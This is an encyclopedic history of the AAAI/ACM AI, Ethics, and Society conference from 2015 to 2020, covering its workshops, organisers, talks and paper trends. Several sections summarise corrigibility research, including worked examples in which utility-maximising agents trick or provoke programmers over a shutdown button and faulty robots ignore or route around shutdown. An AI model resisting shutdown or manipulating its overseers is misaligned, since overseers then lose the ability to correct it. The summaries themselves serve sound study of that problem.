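# The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2018 to 2021

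## From AAAI workshops to a conference, 2015 to 2017

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is an annual academic meeting on the moral, legal and economic effects of artificial intelligence. It first took place in New Orleans in February 2018. Two scholarly societies run it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a membership body for AI researchers and holds a large research conference every winter. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers all of computing and takes part in AIES through SIGAI, its special interest group on AI. Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and economists publish at AIES, though work in each discipline mostly appears in that discipline's own journals and meetings.

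Three AAAI workshops came before the conference. In computer science, a conference plays much the same role as a journal in other fields. Reviewers select full papers, the proceedings are permanent, and hiring committees count the papers. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with lighter review and often unfinished work. AAAI's 2015 programme in Austin had 16 workshops, most lasting a single day (*Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series*, 2015), and one was about AI and ethics.

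Machine ethics is research on building moral rules or moral judgment into machines. Algorithmic fairness is research on measuring and reducing unjust differences in how automated systems treat groups or individuals, for instance in lending or bail decisions. Value alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want or value. A corrigible system lets its makers correct it or shut it down. "Long-term work" means papers whose stated subject is the alignment, control or governance of much more capable future AI, or the risks of racing to build it. This definition is the same for every edition and excludes proofs that a present-day robot obeys its rules, as well as forecasts of AI progress.

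### Austin, 2015

The first workshop met on 25 January 2015, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh edited its papers as *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2015). One of the speakers described the workshop in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*. Nearly all the talks used the trolley problem, Philippa Foot's 1967 case of a person who can switch a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Researchers added a computer to the story and asked whether it may lie about who is on the tracks if it only advises the person at the lever. They also asked what makes people stop checking a machine's decisions and just accept them.

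Other talks were closer to engineering. Michael and Susan Anderson worked on home care, where a machine has to decide when a patient's missed medication is serious enough to report to a health professional. They proposed comparing the machine's choices with those of a board of ethicists. The Liverpool group put an ethical filter over a robot's options and used model checking, an automated proof technique, to show that the filter worked as its programmer intended. The idea came from one of Alan Winfield's robots, which will collide with a person if every other option would let the person fall into a hole.

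All of that is machine ethics for machines that somebody could build in 2015. But AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, the list of the workshop's fourteen papers, also has five titles that count as long-term: "Corrigibility", "Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents", "Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption", "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI" and "Friendly Artificial Intelligence: The Physics Challenge". (Counts by title are rough. Give or take one.)

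According to the Liverpool account, many people at the workshop favoured machines that use a single utility function to score how good each choice is, then take the choice with the highest score. Such a machine might learn to avoid situations in which a human trainer would overrule it. "Corrigibility" is about this problem, which linked the two groups.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, start from a general point about agents that maximise a utility function. Whatever the function is, the agent will usually score worse on it if somebody rewrites the function or turns the agent off, so it has an incentive to prevent both. This holds even if the agent can work out that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of very capable AI, and the fourth,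 Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They reduce the problem to a shutdown button and look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get it pressed.
4. Any agents it builds, and any later versions of itself, obey the button too.
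5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The obvious design uses the normal utility function $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and a shutdown function $U_S$ if somebody does. $U_S$ gives the agent a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down, but choosing $c$ is difficult.

For example, suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent, being shut down is worth $c$, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. The agent can trick them into lowering that chance to 10% or provoke them into raising it to 90%, but doing either reduces the value of its normal work to 9. If $c = 0$, honest work has an expected value of 5 and the trick has $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, so the agent tricks them. If $c = 20$, honest work has an expected value of 15 and provocation has $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 20 =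 18.9$, so the agent provokes them. Soares and colleagues prove the general version of both results. The second failure is arguably worse, because an agent that can't reach its own button could deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it.

With $c = 10$ neither manipulation pays. Armstrong's technique of *utility indifference* generalises this: on shutdown, the agent receives a correction that brings its expected utility up or down to what it would have expected had nobody pressed. For a first action $a_1$ the correction is

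$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a_1].$$

The agent now will not give up anything merely to change the chance that the button will be pressed, and it shuts down when told to. But the design fails in two other ways.

The first failure concerns condition 4. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey shutdown commands would take extra effort. The agent won't make that effort, however small, because the correction cancels any loss it would suffer under $U_S$.

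The second, stranger failure is that the agent generally gains by arranging its own shutdown whenever the news is bad. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given "not pressed" is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues think this might be repaired by replacing the conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning about what would happen if nobody pressed the button, but they are less hopeful about the building site example.

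They also consider making an agent uncertain about its utility function, but reject this as a general solution. Their example is a system told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to steer it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would learn which. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because the programmers gave it the wrong instruction about what to learn. Two years later, a group at Berkeley made uncertainty central to its proposal.

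### Phoenix, 2016

The second workshop met on 13 February 2016. The dblp bibliography's *AAAI Workshop* (2016) lists seven editors for its volume, including Walsh again, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and two people involved in founding AIES, Sven Koenig and Benjamin Kuipers.

AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* lists eleven published papers, four of which have titles that clearly concern long-term questions about AI. According to MIRI's *New paper*, "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, models a universe split into regions, where a capable agent strips resources even from regions it is indifferent to whenever they are worth more than the resources used to extract them. Jessica Taylor's "Quantilizers" proposes an agent that picks at random from the better actions in an ordinary range, whereas a maximiser would search for the single best action and might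 find an extreme one. The other two are "Defining Human Values for Value Learners" and "Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". "Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide" and "Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents" could also be counted as long-term, but their titles are less clear.

But the published list leaves out much of the day. The Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) gives a tentative schedule with three sessions headed "AI & Safety" filling the whole afternoon, from two o'clock to six. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme large-scale risks, and it had a grants programme for AI safety research. Max Tegmark and Richard Mallah were to introduce the programme, followed by thirteen talks on the projects it funded and a panel on the most promising ways to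 keep AI beneficial.

Some of those talks were about very capable future systems, such as Benja Fallenstein's "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests". Others look like ordinary machine learning, such as Fuxin Li's on predicting when a deep network will be wrong, so not all thirteen belong in the long-term count. The funding did bring together people who might not otherwise have met there. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University was scheduled to speak on building ethics into robust AI, and Francesca Rossi, of IBM and the University of Padova, on safety constraints and ethical principles for systems that make collective decisions. Both later joined the AIES steering committee. The institute's money also went to a similar workshop that July at another large AI conference, as the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges.

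The Phoenix workshop also had a poster session. Like most conferences in the field, AIES kept the split between oral papers, which authors present as talks, and poster papers, which they show only as posters.

### San Francisco, 2017

The third workshop, AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society*, has ten papers on its list. Only "The Off-Switch Game" is clearly about long-term issues. Judging by their titles, four others arguably are too: "Value Alignment or Misalignment", "AAAI: An Argument Against Artificial Intelligence", "Social Attitudes of AI Rebellion" and "The Formalization of AI Risk Management and Safety Standards".

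On the strict count, the number of long-term papers falls from five to four to one. With the arguable titles included, it goes from five to six to five, while the total number of papers shrinks. The apparent decline depends almost entirely on how a few titles are read, so it is weak evidence of a real change. Over the three years, between 10 and 16 of the 35 papers are long-term work.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the shutdown problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it does not know exactly what that utility is. The robot moves first. It can immediately take an action worth $U_a$ to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

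Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human, and the human knows which.

| The robot's move | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −6 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 (human allows it) | 0 (human switches it off) | 5 |

Waiting beats the next best move by 3 because the human's veto prevents a half chance of −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this margin $\Delta$ and prove that it is never negative when the human is rational. It is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. The reasoning is the same as in the standard theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker, since the robot gets information from the human's choice.

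The human's choice has to depend on what the action is worth. If the switch turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, half of 2, and the robot would do better to act. In the game, the human's choice does depend on the action's worth, so the robot gains from leaving the switch alone rather than merely being indifferent to it.

It is also why the result needs a fairly competent human. Stay with the same numbers and let the human make the wrong call with probability $q$. Waiting is now worth $5 - 8q$, which drops below 2 once $q$ passes 3/8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which people slip mostly when little is at stake, and a bell-curve belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. They get

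$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the human has better judgment. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. The paper's example of a case where the second term should outweigh the first is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

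Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, however, reduces the value it produces for its user, and the loss gets steeper as the robot has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

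This answers "Corrigibility" less fully than it may seem to, because the game assumes that the robot starts from a correct prior over what the human wants. If the robot's designers mistakenly leave −6 out of its beliefs, it is certain of +10 and gains nothing by waiting. If it also thinks that the human sometimes errs, it does best to bypass her. This is close to the case of the drugged humans, where the mistake is in the part of the system that the uncertainty doesn't cover. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Ryan Carey's reply to the off-switch result appeared later, at the first AIES. Researchers were still building on the model in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

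### Founding the conference

On 8 February 2017, AAAI's president, Subbarao Kambhampati, told members that AAAI and ACM were discussing joint activities on AI and society (Kambhampati 2017, *AAAI 2017 Community Meeting and Business Meeting*). The announcements that followed present the conference as the work of both societies and credit no single person with the idea, though AI Magazine's *AAAI News* (2017) lists Rossi as the contact.

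In the year to June 2017, SIGAI also created two posts for ethics officers, filled by Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei, and it already ran a job fair and a doctoral consortium with AAAI (Koenig, Das and colleagues, 2017, *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*). SIGAI had a 50 percent financial stake in AIES (Koenig, Das and colleagues, 2018, *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*). Koenig, Das and colleagues (2019), in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*, say that SIGAI co-founded the conference "to fill a scientific void".

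Both societies said they started the conference because no one discipline could deal with the effects of AI. They named value alignment, the handling of data and bias, regulation, and the loss of jobs, and wanted experts from ethics, law, economics, history and politics to work on these together "in a scientific context".

AIES's *Steering Committee* lists five members: Conitzer, Kambhampati for AAAI, Koenig for SIGAI, Rossi, and Bobby Schnabel of the University of Colorado Boulder. Three of them had been speakers or editors for the Phoenix workshop, but the new conference also differed from the workshop. SIGAI announced it in 2017 with a plan for one program chair per discipline. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* names Rossi for AI, the economist Jason Furman of Harvard for the workforce, and the philosopher Huw Price of Cambridge. The law chair was still to be decided, but AIES's *The First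 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) shows that Gary Marchant of Arizona State University held the position by the time of the meeting. AIES's *Proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* still describe a conference with program co-chairs from several disciplines.

The call for papers also accommodated people outside computer science. Some journals will not consider results already published in conference proceedings, which is a serious deterrent to anyone whose career depends on journals. Authors could therefore publish a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper. Other submissions could run to six pages plus one for references and were due on 31 October. AIES's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* describes their review as single-blind, meaning that reviewers know who the authors are.

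The call listed twelve topics. It explicitly invited long-term work on value alignment, human-level AI and controlling AI. It also covered machine ethics, including "moral machine decision making" and building ethical AI systems, as well as law, the workforce, social good and trust. "Fairness and transparency" was also on the list, though none of the 35 workshop papers has fairness or bias in its title. FAT*, a separate conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing systems, would hold its first meeting that same winter.

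## New Orleans 2018 and Honolulu 2019

The first AIES began on the evening of 1 February 2018 with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", held in a full auditorium at Tulane University. The panelists were Jason Furman, the computer scientist Peter Stone, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and Paula Boddington, an Oxford philosopher who had just published a book on codes of ethics for AI. The panel's description in AAAI/ACM's *Program Guide* (2018) covers value alignment, bias, regulation and jobs, and mentions superhuman intelligence only in the heading.

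Registration sold out at over 300 people, according to a retrospective by Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei listed in the *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018) of SIGAI's newsletter, AI Matters. Two sponsors worked on long-term risk: the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to civilisation. The others were IBM, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Tulane and the ethics group of the AI company DeepMind.

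Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT gave the opening talk on the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which of two groups of people a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. It had collected 40 million decisions from 3 million people, and the answers differed between clusters of countries. The speakers stressed that they were describing attitudes, not working out the right answers. According to Kuipers and Mattei, readers still kept taking the results as recommendations, and critics doubted that answers about such abstract scenes mean much. The philosopher Patrick Lin talked about more ordinary driving, such as where in its lane a car should sit. He said many of these choices are judgment calls with no right answer.

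Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union spoke on AI in criminal justice and asked technologists to campaign and to advise legislators. The economist Richard Freeman pointed out that people already worried about automation and jobs in the 1960s, and argued for spreading ownership of robots so that more people share the gains. Tenzin Priyadarshi, a Buddhist monk at MIT, closed the meeting by criticizing developers who build things "because we can".

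The programme had 60 papers, not counting the student posters. All 60 had a poster, and 32 also had a ten-minute talk. Kuipers wrote that the meeting reminded him of his first big AI conference, in 1973, where the papers were also "all over the place", "often with little connection to each other". He meant this as a fond description of a young field.

Judging by their titles, two of the 60 papers are long-term work: Ryan Carey's on shutdown commands and Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's on the AI race. "Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems" and "Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots" could arguably be counted too. All four together would make up 7 percent of the papers, compared with 29 to 46 percent at the workshops (10 to 16 of 35). Eleven titles are about fairness, bias or discrimination, up from none at the workshops. The reviewers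 included Stuart Russell and DeepMind's Victoria Krakovna, who both work on long-term safety, so hostile reviewing probably doesn't explain the small share of long-term papers.

### A robot with a mistake in its beliefs

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) replied to the off-switch result by asking what happens if a robot's starting assumptions contain an error. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a robot learns a human's reward function from what she does. MIRI supported Carey's work on the paper.

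In the +10/−6 example, a robot whose designers left out the −6 case would rather act than wait for a human who sometimes errs. A shutdown command doesn't change its mind either, because by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{command}) = \frac{P(\text{command} \mid \text{bad}) \times 0}{P(\text{command})} = 0.$$

The robot concludes that the human pressed the button by accident. The real odds haven't changed, so she now gets 2 on average instead of 5.

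Carey's example uses a sign error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a plus sign in place of the minus and calculates the value as 2 or 54. That robot prefers the risky action whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing it learns from the human about $\theta$ changes its choice. In the 5% of games where the robot has the error and $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She can gain at most 2 in any game, so her average result is negative whatever strategy she uses. Adding a shutdown button makes no difference if the robot is free to ignore it.

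If the engineers hard-code obedience, the human can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot ignores her. A working robot earns 1, a faulty one stops at 0, and the average is 0.9. This is an improvement, but it lasts only until the faulty robot finds a route around the place where the shutdown button works. It will take that route because the human might press the button.

Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the robot a reward of 100 for shutting down, but this makes the working robots shut down as well, so no work gets done. The second is a simple version of Armstrong's utility indifference that calculates the compensation only from the button state onwards. Small differences in reward then determine the robot's behaviour. It lets the human stop it if the detour lowers its reward by 0.01, but takes the detour if doing so adds 0.01, perhaps because the button's parts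 are useful for something else.

He also gives a counterexample to a safeguard in which the robot obeys every order until it can predict the human's choices accurately. In his example, the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot watches the human repeatedly choose the good one, rates its own predictions as perfect, and then does the bad one forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot now ignores the shutdown button.

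He concluded that the shutdown mechanism should be a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that still works when much else in the system is wrong. The robot should also have a slight incentive to keep the module. He thought this was feasible within CIRL but did not build it.

One reply to Carey, in a LessWrong discussion of *cirl corrigibility is fragile*, is that every method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly, and that researchers did not give up on CIRL because of his paper. This is true, but it seems to miss the purpose of a shutdown button, which people want mostly for cases where somebody has implemented something wrongly. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later formally defined a related property, "shutdown instructability", and proved that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour and avoids harm to the user.

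### The rhetoric of an AI race

The other long-term paper shared the prize for best paper. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish between an actual race to develop AI and the habit of describing AI development as one. They argue that both are dangerous because either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They want researchers to push back and to describe AI development in ways that encourage collaboration.

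A made-up example shows how talk alone could do damage. Two equally fast teams are building the same system, and both believe that the winner will take a prize of 100 and the loser will get nothing. A team that skips safety testing beats one that tests, but has a 20% chance of an accident that leaves it with nothing. Testing is therefore worth 50 to a team if its rival tests and 0 if its rival skips, while skipping is worth 80 if its rival tests and 40 if its rival skips. Each team does better by skipping whatever the other does, so both skip and expect 40, although each could have expected 50 if both had tested.

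Suppose instead that the teams believe first place is worth 55 and second place 45. Testing is then worth 50 if the other team tests and 45 if it skips, while skipping is worth 44 or 40, so both teams test. They do so with the same technology and accident rate as before, because their beliefs about the prize have changed, and race rhetoric influences those beliefs.

The example also shows that the argument is weakest if the winner really does take everything. Each team is then right to skip, and softer language won't change that. The teams would need an agreement they could enforce. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the race is real.

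Ó hÉigeartaigh still thinks it largely isn't. He co-wrote the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article on how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to argue for military contracts and against regulation. The article points out that China's main plan for AI does not mention artificial general intelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. He calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He is defending his own thesis, so this is not an independent test of it. A writer in Lawfare similarly objects that AI has no finish line comparable to landing on the Moon, and that rivals have usually copied new weapons quickly.

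The 2018 paper failed as advice to governments. The first line of the American AI Action Plan of 2025 describes the United States as being in a race for global dominance. In September 2026, Donald Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The paper did better as a prediction. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, which is close to the mechanism Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described.

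But talk of an AI race has not ruled out cooperation. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that same September to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is too early to know whether either side will keep to these modest agreements.

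The prize's other winner was "Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks", by Rahul Iyer and colleagues. The paper describes a way to display the internal states of a trained system, such as one that plays games, so that people can follow its choices.

### Honolulu, 2019

Talk of an AI race came up again in Honolulu, where the second conference met from 26 to 28 January 2019. The law professor Ryan Calo gave the first invited talk, on the language people use about AI. He argued that treating AI as a global project calls for different policies than treating it as a race that America must not lose. He also suggested that talking about "ethics" and "governance" implicitly supports a smaller role for government.

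The program chairs were Vincent Conitzer for computer science, Gillian Hadfield for law and policy, Shannon Vallor for philosophy and Andrew McAfee for the economy. According to AAAI/ACM's *Program Guide* (2019), the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative sponsored the meeting again, joined by Google, Facebook, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation. The public panel was now about "responsible" AI.

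Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford, spoke on how organisations should divide tasks and authority between people and AI, and how to reward each. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, argued that "trustworthy" means different things depending on what the user wants from a system. Anca Dragan of Berkeley, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, gave the talk closest to long-term safety. She treated specifying a robot's objective as a joint task for the robot and a person, who may be the engineer. The robot can learn from a push on its arm, a person's choice between two options, or the objective function the engineer wrote, which it treats as imperfect evidence of what the engineer wants.

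The programme had 69 papers: 34 full talks and 35 "spotlights" of about two minutes each. Three titles count as long-term work: "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", "Legible Normativity for AI Alignment" and "Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War", which is about races between AI developers. Two more could arguably be included, one on theories of parenting applied to AI and one on learning people's goals when they sometimes act on impulse. Long-term work was therefore three to five papers, or 4 to 7 percent, a similar share to New Orleans. The number of titles about fairness, bias or discrimination rose from 11 to 18, although one of the 18 is about people's racial bias towards robots.

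Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer of Facebook won the best paper prize for "Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play". An agent that practises only against copies of itself may learn to drive well on the left, then join a group that drives on the right. They added a few observations of the real group to the agent's training so that practice leads it to the group's convention.

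### What fills the gaps in a reward function

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts. Suppose a robot earns a point for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in the way. It can move 10 boxes an hour if it goes straight through and 9 if it goes around. The reward function doesn't account for the vase, so the robot breaks it. An engineer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else in the room that somebody might care about.

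Contracts have the same problem. The parties cannot foresee every case, writing more terms takes time and money, and a court may be unable to check whether someone has kept to a term. Yet a worker paid per box, as the robot is, would walk around the vase because she knows that her employer would object and that a court would probably read a duty of care into the contract. Law and custom supply the unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can also work out which terms the surrounding community would add.

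"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2019) applies results from economics to AI. If an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest, which can happen when schools pay teachers by test scores. Weaker rewards may then be better. This applies less directly to robots. A person paid less per box may slow down and take more care, but a robot that only maximises its score behaves the same whether a box is worth one point or a hundredth of a point, so the engineer has to change what else is in the score.

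The larger difficulty is giving the robot a reason to follow the unwritten rule. The worker knows the rule and has reasons to follow it, such as keeping her job and her colleagues' respect. A robot could predict the rule perfectly and still break the vase. Someone has to make the community's likely disapproval count in the robot's objective, which is a design problem much like the original one. The paper also considers systems that can rewrite their own rewards or manipulate their makers, for which this problem is even harder.

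The same two researchers and McKane Andrus asked in "Legible Normativity for AI Alignment" why societies have "silly rules", meaning rules with no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as many dress codes. They argued that silly rules help people learn whether a group enforces its rules. People rarely see anyone break a serious rule, so a newcomer can't easily learn this from serious rules alone. If 1 encounter in 100 tests a serious rule and another 20 test silly ones, she finds out about 21 times as fast as she would without the silly rules. In their model, silly rules made groups more robust and quicker to adapt when confidence in enforcement changed. An AI that discarded such rules as noise would lose useful information about enforcement.

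### Naming the companies

The best student paper, *Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, 2019), examined whether naming companies in a public audit had led them to improve their products. The audit was *Gender Shades*, which Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had published in 2018 at the first FAT* conference. They tested commercial software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's, and named the three companies that made it, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++.

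Both studies used the same test set of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru had sent the companies their results before publication, a practice borrowed from computer security, where researchers warn a firm about a flaw before announcing it. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the photographs through the three companies' updated products and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

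| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned women, 2018 | Darker-skinned men, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 7.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

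All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women, the worst-served group, had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's and Kairos's 2018 error rates for this group were much closer to the named companies' original rates than to their new ones.

This is good evidence that the audit had an effect, though not proof. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from an even worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used and could have tuned their products to such images. Still, it is unlikely that all three fixed the same fault in the same few months for unrelated reasons.

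Amazon, a sponsor of the conference, objected publicly. It said that guessing a person's sex is facial analysis, and that the results therefore showed nothing about facial recognition, the separate technology that police use to match a face to an identity. It also said that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version of its software, and that it had tested the current version itself and found no significant differences in accuracy between ethnic groups.

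Buolamwini answered that a company whose software fails on some faces in one task should expect people to check its other face products. She also argued that a company's internal test means little unless outsiders know who is in the photographs, since a set made up mostly of white men can hide a high error rate for everyone else. Amazon was right that analysis differs from recognition and that the study did not measure recognition, but the study had measured a feature that Amazon was selling, in the version on sale at the time. That spring a group of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, publicly defended the study and asked Amazon to stop selling its software to the police. Raji and Buolamwini returned to AIES the next year, in New York, with further work on auditing face recognition.

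## New York 2020

The third AIES met at the Hilton Midtown in New York on 7 and 8 February 2020. Its program chairs were Annette Markham of Aarhus University, Julia Powles of the University of Western Australia, Anne L. Washington of New York University and Toby Walsh, who had edited the papers of the first workshop in 2015.

AIES's *Call for Papers* for 2020 opens with eleven concerns, including surveillance, inequality, power relations and accountability. The 2018 call opened with four, and value alignment, which was listed first, is the only one missing from the 2020 opening. It appears later as one of 23 suggested topics, but "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" are gone. The nearest replacements are "Meaningful control, safety, and security of AI" and "Speculative future AI design and implications". The chairs also wanted ethnographic and aesthetic work, and people with "lived experience"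 of AI's effects.

The invited talks matched the new list. Charlton McIlwain of New York University gave a free public lecture the evening before the meeting. According to AIES's *Computerize the Race Problem?*, he argued that the builders of the first "thinking" machines ignored the civil rights activists of the 1960s, sided with industry and government, and treated the activists as a problem for computers to solve. The public evening in New York, AIES's *Navigating Surveillant Lands*, combined poetry and dance with a discussion of policing in Chicago, New York and Kashmir, whereas the public event in New Orleans had been a panel on superhuman intelligence.

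AIES also published abstracts of the other four talks. Peter Dabrock, chair of the German Ethics Council, thought informed consent no longer protects people's data, and wanted people to be able to steer how others use their data at every stage of processing. Anita Gurumurthy, who runs the Indian organisation IT for Change, argued that technology companies use trade deals to loosen restrictions on data flows and strengthen protection for trade secrets, which deprives poorer countries of their economic independence. Gina Neff of Oxford thought AI ethics paid too much attention to designers and too little to how people and institutions use what they design. The lawyer Frank Pasquale spoke about machines that judge people. He distinguished a first wave of research, in which researchers try to make existing systems fairer, from a second, in which they question the structures behind those systems.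 None of the five abstracts mentions much more capable future AI.

The submitted papers were more mixed. AIES received 211 and accepted 71, 34 as talks and 37 as posters. At least nine of the 71 papers listed in AIES's *Accepted papers* have an author from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which then housed the Centre for the Governance of AI, or from one of two Cambridge centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. All three institutes are known for work on the long-term future of AI.

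Most of the nine papers, though, are about AI that already existed. Only three papers in the programme clearly count as long-term work: the talk "Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play" and the posters on attainable utility preservation and the Windfall Clause. Five more arguably count, on near-term and long-term research, centralised AI governance, data efficiency, learning norms from stories, and "value-aligned systems". Long-term work therefore makes up one to three of the talks and two to five of the posters, or 4 to 11 percent of the programme, compared with 4 to 7 percent in Honolulu. Nineteen titles are about fairness, bias or discrimination, one more than the year before.

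The chairs' new priorities probably affected the speakers more than the papers, because chairs choose speakers directly, while the papers depend on who submits. Review was also double-blind by then, so reviewers were not supposed to know which institute a paper came from.

### What Americans worried about

One of the Oxford talks, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), presented a survey covering both sets of concerns. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, and 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management. Each person also rated the importance of five problems from a list of 13, on a scale from 0 to 3, and estimated how likely each was to affect many people within ten years.

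All 13 problems averaged above 2, or "somewhat important". Privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance and online manipulation ranked highest, and the invited speakers talked about similar topics. Respondents thought value alignment, biased hiring software and a US-China arms race somewhat less likely. The lowest group included a failure of critical AI systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and bias in criminal justice, which is a central subject of fairness research.

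That last result is odd, because the question on value alignment described much smaller harms. Zhang and Dafoe think people gave lower ratings to problems that seemed unlikely. If so, the ratings don't show how much people would care about a catastrophe they considered likely.

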